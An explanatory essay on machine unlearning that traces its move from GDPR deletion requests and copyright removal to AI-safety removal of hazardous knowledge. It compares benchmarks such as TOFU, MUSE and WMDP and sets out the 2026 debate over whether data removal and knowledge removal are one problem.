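# Machine unlearning for legal compliance and for AI safety: what carries over between them

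## How one term came to cover two kinds of removal

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model, either the effect of particular training examples or an ability or body of knowledge it learned from its training data. Most of the early work aimed to help companies honour people's requests to delete their personal data. Researchers have since applied the name to removing copyrighted books and, more recently, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems.

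### Why a model has no record to delete

A database stores each record separately, so an administrator can delete one without changing the others. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, has no separate place for each training example. It consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures the error in the model's predictions, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many steps, each parameter has been influenced slightly by a very large number of examples, and none corresponds to a single example.

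*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why training is hard to run backwards. Nobody has a practical way to compute how much one example changed the parameters of a large network. Each training step also builds on the previous ones, so an early example affects every step after it. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data end in different parameters, and an engineer cannot find one record's contribution by comparing two finished models.

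The obvious way to remove a record is to leave it out and train the model again. The examples to be removed are called the forget set. The retain set is the remaining data, or a sample of it, which engineers use to preserve the model's other abilities. A model trained from scratch without the forget set is the retrained reference, which an unlearned model should match. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", but it often takes too much computation to be practical. The smallest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). That is 21 years on a single graphics processor, and one person's deletion request would mean repeating the training.

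Retraining also requires the original data, which whoever holds the model may no longer be able to access (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Unlearning*). Even with the data, someone must find everything to be left out. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Most methods for large models therefore alter the finished model by fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training on chosen examples. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. To avoid the heavy computation of retraining a reference model, testers often check the result with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. This works because a model tends to fit its training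 examples more closely than similar examples it wasn't trained on.

### From support vector machines to the right to erasure

The oldest work in this line, *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000), presented a training algorithm and did not concern anyone's rights. Support vector machines are classifiers that separate two classes of examples with a boundary, and only the examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position. The algorithm adds examples one at a time, adjusting the influence of the others so that the solution stays optimal after each addition. It can also run in reverse, removing an example and producing exactly the boundary that training without it would have given.

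Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this "decremental unlearning" and used it to estimate accuracy. To predict how a classifier will do on new cases, a developer can remove one training example, check whether the classifier still gets that example right, and repeat this for every example. This ordinarily requires at least partial retraining for each example, but their method takes only about one extra pass through the data.

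Fifteen years later, Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) introduced the phrase "machine unlearning", which gave the field its name, and the idea that a system should be able to forget on request. Later writers, including Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026), credit Cao and Yang with coining "unlearning" itself, but the word already appears in the 2000 paper.

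Cao and Yang gave three reasons for wanting that, and only the first was privacy. Researchers had shown that a model for setting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, leaked patients' genetic markers. The European Union's highest court had also recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014, and by that October Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results to comply. The second reason was security. An attacker who adds false examples to a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the detector's owner then needs to remove those examples. The third was usefulness. A member of their laboratory kept receiving news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* after a friend searched for it on his laptop, even though he had deleted the search.

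Cao and Yang's method suits models that depend on the data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, needs to know how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. If its owner keeps those counts, forgetting a message means subtracting that message's words and recalculating. They applied the method to a reimplementation of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, which took over a day to retrain and less than a second to unlearn a polluted sample. Neural networks cannot be reduced to a few sums because each training step's calculations on the data depend on the results of all earlier steps. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that the method fails for such models.

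In April 2016, the EU adopted the law that came to dominate the subject, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Article 17 gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds, such as that the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose, the person has withdrawn consent, or the organisation has processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, public health, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair.

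Article 17 does not mention trained models. Bogen and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers commonly read it as covering them, but that this reading is still very much open to debate. They think that requiring a whole model to be deleted because one person in many thousands has asked would probably be an extreme interpretation. Bourtoule and colleagues loosely describe the duty as one of taking "reasonable steps" towards erasure. In Article 17, those words apply to the narrower duty to tell other organisations that hold copies of data made public, not to the duty to erase.

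The right to erasure gave unlearning researchers a specific user to design for, a person who wants a known set of records removed from a known model. Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training for that user. It reduces the computation needed for retraining by limiting in advance how much of the training any one record can affect.

Suppose a company splits a million customer records into 20 shards of 50,000, trains a separate model on each shard, and lets the 20 models vote on every prediction. One customer then asks for deletion. With a single model, the company would have to retrain on 999,999 records. With shards, it retrains one model on 49,999 records and leaves the other 19 alone, since they were not trained on that customer's data. Training time is proportional to the number of examples, so the deletion takes about a twentieth as long.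 The company can also train each model on its shard in slices, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the parameters before each new slice. Retraining then restarts from the last copy saved before the deleted record was added. With 50 slices, this makes retraining up to 25 times faster again if the record was in the last slice.

Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the result is a model that the company could have obtained by never having the record. The savings shrink as the number of simultaneous requests grows. If 20 customers, scattered at random, ask at once, about 13 of the 20 shards will contain at least one of them. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs, with less than two percentage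 points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each small model had too little training data. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut the loss to about two points.

Bourtoule and colleagues deliberately set aside Cao and Yang's second motive, the polluted training set. They reasoned that someone cleaning up after an attacker wants to recover the lost accuracy, which is a far weaker demand than removing all of the data's influence from the model. Surveys such as that of Xu and colleagues still listed security among the uses of unlearning, but the privacy case had set the standard, which was a model trained without the data.

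### Language models change what has to go

Large language models caused two problems for this arrangement. Sharding suits them poorly, because much of their ability comes from training one big model on a great deal of data. Trained to predict the next token of a text, they can also reproduce some passages from their training data word for word.

In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda became the subject of a lawsuit after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite that case and the right to be forgotten as reasons to remove text from a model after training. They tested removal on 200-token passages rather than on text anyone had asked them to remove. The passages came from a public set of 15,000 known to be fairly easy to extract from models, drawn from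 sources including computer code, software licences and Wikipedia. They reversed the usual training objective on those passages, and counted a passage as forgotten once the model was no better at reproducing it than at reproducing text it had never seen.

The goal, then, was to remove exact wording, which is narrower than the name "knowledge unlearning" suggests. The standard for success had also changed. Jang and colleagues compared the altered model's performance on the target text with its performance on unfamiliar text, and did not use a retrained model as a reference.

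The following year, Eldan and Russinovich applied unlearning to copyright rather than privacy. They cited the lawsuits AI companies faced over training data and chose the Harry Potter books as a demonstration, though they mention no request from J. K. Rowling or her publishers. Their stated aim was the classical one of imitating a model retrained on the same dataset without the books. To test removal, though, they checked whether the model could still produce or recall Harry Potter content. After about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon", while its scores on standard tests of general ability fell only slightly.

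One of these aims can be met without the other. A model retrained without the novels, but with the reviews, film coverage and fan pages on the web, would very probably still name Ron and Hermione. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to remove the subject as well as the text; they write of making the model forget the *link* between the name "Harry Potter" and magic. Others soon questioned whether they had succeeded. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Shi and colleagues used membership inference to identify passages of the Harry Potter corpus that still looked like training data after the unlearning, though it adds that a motivated adversary may be too strict a test for so large a body of text. A short reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), also found the removal harder than the original paper had reported.

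In 2024 Li and colleagues brought the term into AI safety. They proposed unlearning knowledge that could help a malicious person develop biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks, and published WMDP, a set of questions for measuring how much of this knowledge a model has. Researchers worried about misuse wanted this removal, rather than data subjects or copyright owners, and it didn't matter to them whose documents the knowledge had come from.

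When a customer asks for deletion, the forget set contains everything that must be removed, but when a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of weapons, the forget set is only a sample of the countless documents that touch on the topic. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can drop a particular paper on designing novel viruses from the training data, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is not an item in any dataset, and a model may work it out from chemistry that nobody would think of deleting.

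By then the word had also come to cover erasing artistic styles, toxic language, biases and hidden backdoors. Liu sorts the motives into two groups. In "access revocation", somebody takes back private or copyrighted data and may be entitled to proof that it is gone. In "model correction", a developer fixes something undesirable in the model. No law requires the fix, so a result that works well enough in practice may not need a formal guarantee. Liu puts hazardous knowledge in the second group but treats both as unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues think the shared name has done harm because it leads researchers to judge algorithms by the wrong measures.

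It is an open question whether these kinds of removal are one problem, with different people asking for the removal, or several problems that share a name and some algorithms. The answer determines how far a method built and tested for deletion requests can be trusted to make a model less dangerous.

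## The view that one toolkit serves both purposes

Many researchers treat the removal of personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge as one technical problem. In each case, they argue, the engineer starts with a trained model, a forget set and a retain set. An unlearning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model does poorly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. The procedure does not depend on who asked for the removal or why. On this view, an algorithm that can remove a novelist's life story without damaging the rest of the model should also be able to remove a virology protocol, given suitable examples.

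There is also a practical argument for a shared toolkit. A company with a large language model can face all three demands at once, and retraining the model is too expensive a way to meet any of them. If each demand has its own researchers with their own code, different groups write much the same fine-tuning program, and nobody learns whether a method that worked in one setting would work in another.

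### One codebase for three benchmarks

OpenUnlearning, a free software package, puts this view into practice. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) explain that they built it because researchers had tied their programs to particular benchmarks, the standard sets of data and tests used to compare methods. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published alongside the WMDP questions, was implemented only for WMDP. Another algorithm, NPO, had different formulations for different benchmarks, and a third, UNDIAL, ran on none of the three most-used ones. Readers therefore could not tell which method was best just by comparing the published scores.

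The package defines unlearning as eliminating the influence of the forget set from a language model in order "to remove associated model capabilities". Dorna and colleagues take this definition from *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Sijia Liu and colleagues. (He is not the Liu who wrote *Machine Unlearning in 2024*.) Deletion requests have long aimed to eliminate the data's influence, and people worried about weapons want to remove capabilities. The definition treats the loss of capabilities as a result of eliminating the data's influence.

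The package includes three benchmarks. TOFU has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. A model learns them through fine-tuning, and the researcher then tries to make it forget some of the authors. MUSE does something similar with news articles and books, and tests for copied wording, remembered facts and privacy. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with collections of documents to use as forget sets. In their 2025 preprint, Dorna and colleagues counted nine unlearning algorithms and 16 evaluations, and they had released more than 450 checkpoints (saved copies of models). The package also had three stress tests, in which a researcher trains the model on the forgotten material again, stores its parameters at lower precision, or searches its internal states for the supposedly forgotten material.

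A researcher runs an experiment by writing a short configuration file that names the model, the data, the algorithm and the tests. Moving to another benchmark mostly means changing the file. Someone with a new algorithm writes and registers it once, and can then try it on invented authors, newspaper articles or documents about viruses. This works because the inputs are alike. For example, MUSE's articles and WMDP's documents are both running text, so the same code can load either.

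The project grew out of the compliance side. Three of its developers, Maini, Lipton and Kolter, had earlier helped to create TOFU. According to the change log in its code repository, locuslab's *open unlearning*, the project replaced TOFU's own code on 27 February 2025 and added RMU on 9 March. The first public version included only the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, and the developers added WMDP later. By the time they presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2025, the published abstract of *OpenUnlearning* listed 13 algorithms, up from nine in the preprint, but the number of benchmarks was still three. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues counted at least five methods contributed by other researchers and more than 100 forks (copies that other people make to modify the code).

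Measures have also moved between benchmarks, and one case shows how much work it takes to share them. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms and found that only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Their leakage score uses membership inference to try to distinguish the forget set from similar passages the model never saw. If the model had never seen the forget set either, the test should do no better than chance. In practice the two groups never match perfectly, so the score compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference model instead of with chance.

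TOFU had no unseen authors to serve as the comparison group, so Dorna and colleagues generated some with the same language model and prompts that had produced the original 200 invented authors. They could then compute MUSE's leakage score on TOFU, and they added more membership tests to both benchmarks. Two tools from safety work are now also used with TOFU: RMU and the general-ability tests that researchers had been using with WMDP.

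The leakage score, however, only carried over from one compliance benchmark to another. It requires a reference model trained without the forget set. TOFU and MUSE can provide one because their creators added the forget set by fine-tuning and can fine-tune a second copy without it. WMDP starts from existing models that learned biology during a very large training run. Nobody has a copy of those models trained without the dangerous material, so the score in its present form cannot be used on WMDP.

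### Surveys that define a single field

Several surveys define the field as broadly as OpenUnlearning does. Liu's *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, for instance, lists techniques for removing known training examples alongside those for removing something as vague as "knowledge".

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), give a formal definition. Let p₀ be the probabilities that the original model assigns to possible outputs, and p* the probabilities that the retrained reference would assign. Unlearning means finding a model whose probabilities, p_u, are as close as possible to p*:

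p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

Here D is any measure of distance between two probability distributions, and the search runs over every model the chosen algorithm can produce. Because the formula depends only on outputs, it covers both methods that change the parameters and methods that instead add instructions to the user's prompt. Ren and colleagues cite privacy and copyright rules as the legal background, chiefly the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, along with a 2023 US executive order. RMU appears in the same table as the other methods, although its developers designed it to remove hazardous knowledge.

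Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether the designer intends to remove information or only suppress it. As a qualification, they suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, sets a higher standard for safety, writing that unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour even after attempts to extract the knowledge or small amounts of fine-tuning. Output suppression alone would not meet that standard. So people who agree that there is one task can still disagree about which purpose demands more.

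Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that accommodates this disagreement in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to 25 August 2026. Their definition starts from a request rather than a dataset. The target of the request may be a set of training records, a fact about a person, or a capability such as using a particular tool. If the target is a set of records, the retrained reference remains the standard. But they point out that requests "need not identify a training subset", because people may not know which records taught the model a given fact or skill. Such a request must specify its own target and standard of success.

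The problem has the same form for both purposes. Xu, Du and colleagues write that most optimisation-based methods minimise a sum with one term for removing the target and another for keeping the retained abilities, sometimes with a penalty for moving too far from the original parameters. They also judge every request in the same way. Before running any tests, the tester sets a maximum for the target's remaining influence, a minimum for the model's remaining usefulness, and a maximum for changes in unrelated behaviour. The model passes only if it stays within all three limits on every route and under every kind of attack that the request covers.

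For a customer's deletion request, remaining influence might mean the success rate of membership inference, assuming no attacker can alter the parameters. For knowledge of pathogens, it might mean the score on WMDP after an attacker has spent a week fine-tuning the model. The tests differ a great deal, but they follow the same procedure, in which one chooses a measure of remaining influence and specifies what an attacker can do. This is probably the most defensible version of the one-field view, because it does not require a method that passes the first test to pass the second.

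### How policy reports made the same move

The interim report that Bengio chaired was an early attempt by governments to agree on the science of AI safety. Seventy-five experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel. The report's section on hazardous capabilities introduces unlearning as "originally proposed as a way to protect privacy and copyright", then discusses using it to remove abilities that could help people make explosives, make biological or chemical weapons, or attack computer systems. Bengio writes that removing them "would improve safety", but he doesn't formally recommend it. He warns that the methods often fail to remove things robustly and can damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

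That account leaves out Cao and Yang's security motive. The section also refers readers to a later section on privacy methods, but unlearning does not appear there. The report therefore claims a common origin without examining whether the methods suit both uses.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no longer mention that origin where they discuss safeguards. They describe unlearning as training with algorithms that suppress harmful capabilities, giving biological threats and realistic images of naked people as examples. They think it can make models substantially safer, though it also removes some legitimate uses, and they call current algorithms fragile. They also report that researchers have struggled to make open-weight models resist fine-tuning that restores the capabilities. The change may have little to do with unlearning, since the 2026 edition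 covers only risks that arise in the most advanced systems and leaves out privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition included.

Scientists from several countries take a similar line in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026. They present unlearning as a way to suppress capabilities in high-risk domains, and they call for better data, loss functions (the quantities that training minimises), optimisation techniques and configurations. OpenUnlearning lets researchers swap much the same parts, so someone who sees unlearning as one field could read the list as an argument for common tools.

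The reports are still weak evidence for the view. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey from which Dorna and colleagues took their definition, was in the writing group of both the interim report and the 2026 edition, so the reports and the survey may agree partly because some of the same people wrote them.

### Whether shared code shows a shared problem

A sceptic can accept that the same software serves both purposes and still deny that they are one problem. The same fine-tuning code can teach a model French or teach it to summarise contracts, but those are different tasks. OpenUnlearning needs only a list of examples to push the model away from, and people can write such a list for almost any purpose.

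Some of the points Dorna and colleagues make support the sceptic. They divide benchmarks into "fine-grained" ones such as TOFU and MUSE, which target particular training data, and "open-ended" ones such as WMDP, which aim to erase a broad concept or behaviour without a defined set of data to forget. They warn that a measure built for one benchmark may give misleading results on another. For instance, MUSE's test of factual knowledge expects answers of a word or so, but TOFU's answers are full sentences, so a model given that test on TOFU can score well by reproducing the sentence pattern without the fact. They also write that the division into forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny.

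TOFU is weak evidence for this view for another reason. Its data describes fictional authors, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark, and removing that data's influence also removes the knowledge. The two halves of the common definition of unlearning therefore coincide by design. In hazardous biology, the forget set is only a sample of the relevant material, so removing its influence does not guarantee that the knowledge is removed.

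Supporters of this view reasonably reply that a field can be worth treating as one even if its goals differ. Medicine uses common methods to test drugs against very different diseases. Common code also lets researchers find out where the purposes diverge, which was hard to do when each method existed in only one setting. When Dorna and colleagues ran RMU on TOFU, for example, it ranked second of eight methods but considerably reduced the model's general ability.

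They can also point to common failures. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in four bits instead of the usual 16, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model that had passed MUSE's privacy-leakage test failed it after this kind of compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports the same weakness in existing methods for removing hazardous knowledge, though only on multiple-choice questions. A developer who had read about the privacy failure had good reason to check whether compression also undermined the removal of hazardous knowledge.

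That is evidence that engineering lessons carry over, but it doesn't show much more, because methods that make similar small changes to the parameters will probably fail in similar ways whatever they are used for. A harder test is whether the methods that do best at removing a person's records also tend to do best at removing dangerous knowledge, as they should if the two are one problem. Dorna and colleagues compared the methods only on TOFU and acknowledge that their findings need extending to other settings, so evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

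## The view that two different problems share one name

Two position papers from 2026 argue that removing particular training data and removing knowledge are separate problems, and that there is no good reason to expect a method built for one to solve the other. Triantafillou and colleagues released theirs in April, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026) presented *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* at the machine-learning conference ICML in July. The two papers divide the field in nearly the same way but disagree about which problem should keep the name "unlearning". If the division is right, a ranking of methods by how well they remove information about invented authors, like the one Dorna and colleagues produced, is not much help in choosing a method for removing virology knowledge.

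### Two reference models

Training is partly random, so nobody can require an unlearned model to equal a retrained one parameter for parameter. Researchers compare probabilities instead. Let A(D) be the model that training procedure A produces from dataset D. Let S be the forget set, D∖S the data without it, and U the model that comes out of the unlearning algorithm. Data removal succeeds, within a tolerance (ε, δ), if both of these hold for every set R of possible models:

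Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

For any property a model might have, such as answering a certain question correctly, the unlearning algorithm must produce models with that property about as often as retraining would. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.105, leaving δ aside. So if 20% of retrained models would answer the question correctly, between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models may do so. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal for every property.

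Ginart and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind in 2019, borrowing the inequalities from research on differential privacy. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions, motivated by users of online services who want to withdraw their data, and proved that an algorithm can satisfy it. After each request, the algorithm takes a few training steps from the previous model and adds random noise to hide the small remaining difference from the model that retraining would have produced. The proof covers only convex models, in which the error forms a single bowl when plotted against the parameters, so training always heads for the same lowest region. The error of a neural network doesn't have that shape, so for a language model the definition is a goal that this algorithm isn't proven to meet.

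Knowledge removal uses the same comparison with a different reference. Let T be every example in the training data that shows the topic or behaviour. The algorithm still receives only S, which is usually a small part of T, but its output must match A(D∖T), a model trained without any examples of the topic or behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues call matching A(D∖S) "untraining" and matching A(D∖T) "unlearning". Unlearning in this sense requires the algorithm to generalise from some examples of a topic to the rest, much as learning does. If S contains every example in T, the two goals are the same.

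Triantafillou and colleagues describe the second definition as conceptual, because in practice a developer may be unable to list everything in T. With large language models, even S is uncertain, because researchers usually start from a model that someone else trained, and the documents they use as a forget set may never have been in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to be loosened to cover that case.

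### What each goal requires of the same 100 papers

The goals can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A developer trains a model on a corpus that includes 10,000 papers on one virology topic, then gives an unlearning algorithm 100 of them. The original model correctly answers 70% of a set of four-option questions on the topic. Retraining without the 100 papers would lower that to 69%. Retraining without all 10,000 would lower it to 30%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, because general biology knowledge helps with a few questions.

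The right score for data removal is 69%, and the original model is already within a point of it. An algorithm that lowers the score to 30% has failed, because it has destroyed knowledge from 9,900 papers nobody asked it to remove. The right score for knowledge removal is 30%, so a model at 69% has kept 39 of the 40 points it should have lost. A score of 10% would be wrong for both, because a model that scores well below guessing probably still recognises the right answers and has learned to avoid them.

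A correct topic score does not prove that data removal has worked. Suppose one of the 100 papers contains a patient's details that appear nowhere else in the corpus, and the model can recite them. Retraining without that paper would stop the model from reciting the details but barely change its topic score, so the unlearned model must also stop reciting them.

Triantafillou and colleagues use two measures to separate these effects. An example's memorisation score is how much better models do on it when it was in their training data than when it wasn't. Cross-influence is the effect that training on a set of examples has on other examples. The patient's details would have a high memorisation score. The 100 papers together have a cross-influence of one percentage point on the topic questions.

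Data removal can therefore have very different results, even when an engineer does it perfectly. If the model did not memorise the examples and they have little cross-influence, the model should stay as it is. If the model memorised them but they taught it little else, it should lose only those examples. If the forget set supplied most of what the model knew about a subject, the model should lose the whole subject. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore reject the common labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether those labels describe what the engineer feeds into the algorithm or what the algorithm does to the model.

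A model trained with differential privacy is the clearest case of data removal without knowledge removal. As Liu explains, the usual procedure caps the size of each example's contribution to a training step and then adds random noise to hide it. This guarantees that training with or without any single example gives models that satisfy the two inequalities above. The original model therefore already meets the definition of data removal for that example, and an unlearning algorithm can return it unchanged. But the model can still learn what 10,000 papers have in common, since that doesn't depend on any one of them. If it scores 65% on the virology questions, knowledge removal still has to lower that score to about 30%.

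The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In its simplest form, where δ is zero, removing 100 examples multiplies ε by 100. If ε is 0.1 for one paper, it is 10 for the whole forget set. The inequality then allows a ratio of up to e^10, or about 22,000, which rules out almost nothing. So differential privacy makes data removal unnecessary for one person's record, but not automatically for 100 papers. It is also expensive, and Liu thinks it is practical for fine-tuning a large model but much less so for the main training run.

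### Who gets to keep the word

Triantafillou and colleagues keep "unlearning" for knowledge removal. They offer "un-memorizing" and "un-generalizing" as substitutes for anyone who thinks the old usage is too entrenched to change. Yoon and colleagues instead reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, because that is what researchers working on deletion requests originally promised. By their definition, unlearning succeeds when the distance between the unlearned model and the retrained reference is below some limit. Researchers may choose any reasonable measure of distance as long as the reference stays the same. Removing knowledge of pathogens from a model would therefore clearly count as unlearning for Triantafillou and colleagues but not for Yoon and colleagues.

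The disagreement about whether knowledge removal has a right answer matters more than the choice of word. Triantafillou and colleagues think the right answer is the behaviour of a model that never saw the topic, even if nobody can compute it. Yoon and colleagues think the training data does not settle what a model should not disclose, how far the ban extends or what the model should do instead, so someone has to decide. They therefore classify the other methods by what the designer intends.

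| Intent | What the designer does | How a retrained model might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Lowers the probability of the target text | It may still give similar text some probability, having seen the information elsewhere |
| Obfuscation | Makes the model's predictions on the topic close to random | It may answer confidently from the remaining data, or fail in a consistent way |
| Editing | Trains in a replacement answer while holding other answers steady | It has no reason to give that particular replacement |
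| Refusal | Trains the model to decline questions on the topic | It may answer fully or partly, or get the answer wrong |
| Control at inference time | Detects relevant prompts and alters them before the model processes them, leaving the parameters unchanged | It behaves the same way when nobody is filtering its prompts |

In their conference slides, Yoon and colleagues assign a goal to each application: matching a retrained model for the GDPR, suppression for copyright takedowns, refusal for safety, and editing for knowledge updates. Refusal seems too narrow a goal for safety. It may be enough for a chatbot that its developer controls, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing. Li and colleagues wanted to deny malicious users the knowledge itself, and that goal is closer to what Triantafillou and colleagues define.

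The two classifications differ most on copyright. Triantafillou and colleagues count stopping a model from generating exact sentences from the Harry Potter books as data removal, and erasing an artistic style as knowledge removal. Yoon and colleagues pair takedowns with suppression, which fits a publisher who mainly wants the sentences to stop appearing. Retraining without the books might not achieve that, since websites quote famous passages. Suppression would fit less well if the publisher objected to the model having benefited from the books.

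Yoon and colleagues take that kind of objection seriously in another dispute. Suppose a company trains its model on step-by-step mathematical solutions that it generated with a competitor's model, in breach of the competitor's terms of use, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. The competitor then demands that the company unlearn the solutions. If the company only trains its model not to reproduce them, the model will still be better at solving new problems than a model retrained without the solutions. On Yoon and colleagues' definition, the company has not complied, and wanting to preserve the model's general abilities does not excuse it. Data removal can therefore require the loss of a whole skill. Triantafillou and colleagues would reach the same result for a different reason, which is that the solutions have high cross-influence.

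### What the distinction would change

A developer who confuses the goals may choose the wrong test. Membership inference is a standard check on data removal, but Triantafillou and colleagues consider it inappropriate for dangerous knowledge. In the invented example, the test might show no sign that the 100 papers were ever in the training data, while the model still answered 69% of the questions. Triantafillou and colleagues also doubt that every algorithm should have to meet all of MUSE's criteria, since avoiding copied wording, forgetting facts and preventing privacy leakage serve different goals.

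Confusing the two problems also makes results hard to interpret. Researchers found that NPO, an algorithm in OpenUnlearning, can stop a model from producing a target sentence while leaving it able to express the same content in other words. NPO lowers the probability of the exact sentence, and some of that probability moves to paraphrases. This is a failure if the aim was to remove the knowledge, but it may not be if the aim was to remove one document's influence, because a model retrained without the document might produce the paraphrases too. Triantafillou and colleagues say that nobody has properly established which aim NPO serves. They also cite experiments in which algorithms built for data removal failed badly when given only some of the corrupted training examples.

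There is some evidence on the other side. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that training a model to unlearn instructions for theft could also make it lose instructions for making a bomb, even though the forget set contained no bomb instructions. They suggest this happens because harmful answers resemble one another inside the model. If so, an algorithm may generalise well when the target is a *kind of answer*, which is closer to refusal than to lost knowledge. It would be risky to assume that it generalises equally well from one paper on viruses to the next.

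### Objections to drawing the line

The distinction predates the 2026 paper by Triantafillou and colleagues, which says the literature had not yet observed it. In 2024 Liu separated "example unlearning", where the engineer knows which data to remove, from "concept/knowledge unlearning", where the request gives at best a few samples. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote, had already reported that the field lacked a settled formal definition. The 2026 paper adds a reference model for each goal and the observation that an engineer can pursue either one with the same forget set.

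*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* also describes a criticism of using retrained models as the standard for unlearning. Changing the details of the training procedure can shift the distribution of retrained models, so a model might be free of the forget set's influence and still not match a particular retrained model. Both 2026 papers rely on this standard. Yoon and colleagues would have researchers train the reference model with the same settings as the original, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that those settings give the only legitimate counterfactual.

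Yoon and colleagues focus more on practical objections. Retraining a large model is often infeasible, and critics conclude that a definition based on retraining is useless. Yoon and colleagues reply that the difficulty of a goal doesn't justify giving its name to an easier one. Researchers can use a stand-in, such as the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, or a model small enough to retrain, and explain what the stand-in fails to capture. Researchers without a stand-in can claim only that the model no longer discloses the material.

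Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing a model from outputting the text is often enough when the only danger is that a user will see it. It is not enough when someone is entitled to have the data's influence removed, or when later fine-tuning or compression of the model may bring the material back.

A model retrained without the deleted data might also behave in ways nobody wants. It might invent an answer, or give the correct one because the same fact appears in a source the developer is allowed to use. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes as part of data removal. A developer who wants the model to stay silent in either case is setting a policy, and should test for silence directly.

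They are more open to compromise than their paper's title suggests. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", provided the qualifiers determined what evidence researchers must provide. They object to papers that begin with the right to erasure and end with a low score on questions about the forget set, without any comparison with a reference. That complaint is fair, and researchers could address it without renaming the field.

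Triantafillou and colleagues concede a more basic objection. When the forget set contains only part of a topic, knowledge removal has no unique solution, because that part fits infinitely many definitions of the whole topic. They reply that they claim only that the two goals differ, not that anyone can achieve either.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a novelist complains that a model writes like her. Retraining it without her twelve novels might change little, because the model could have learned her style from parodies, fan fiction and writers she influenced. Her complaint is about knowledge removal, but to define the reference model, someone must decide what else counts as an example of her style, such as whether to include other novels in her genre with similar dialogue. Her own novels don't determine the answer, so Yoon and colleagues have a point when they say that such requests depend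 on policy. Once someone has drawn the boundary, though, researchers could still create a reference by training a small model without everything inside it, and compare methods against that.

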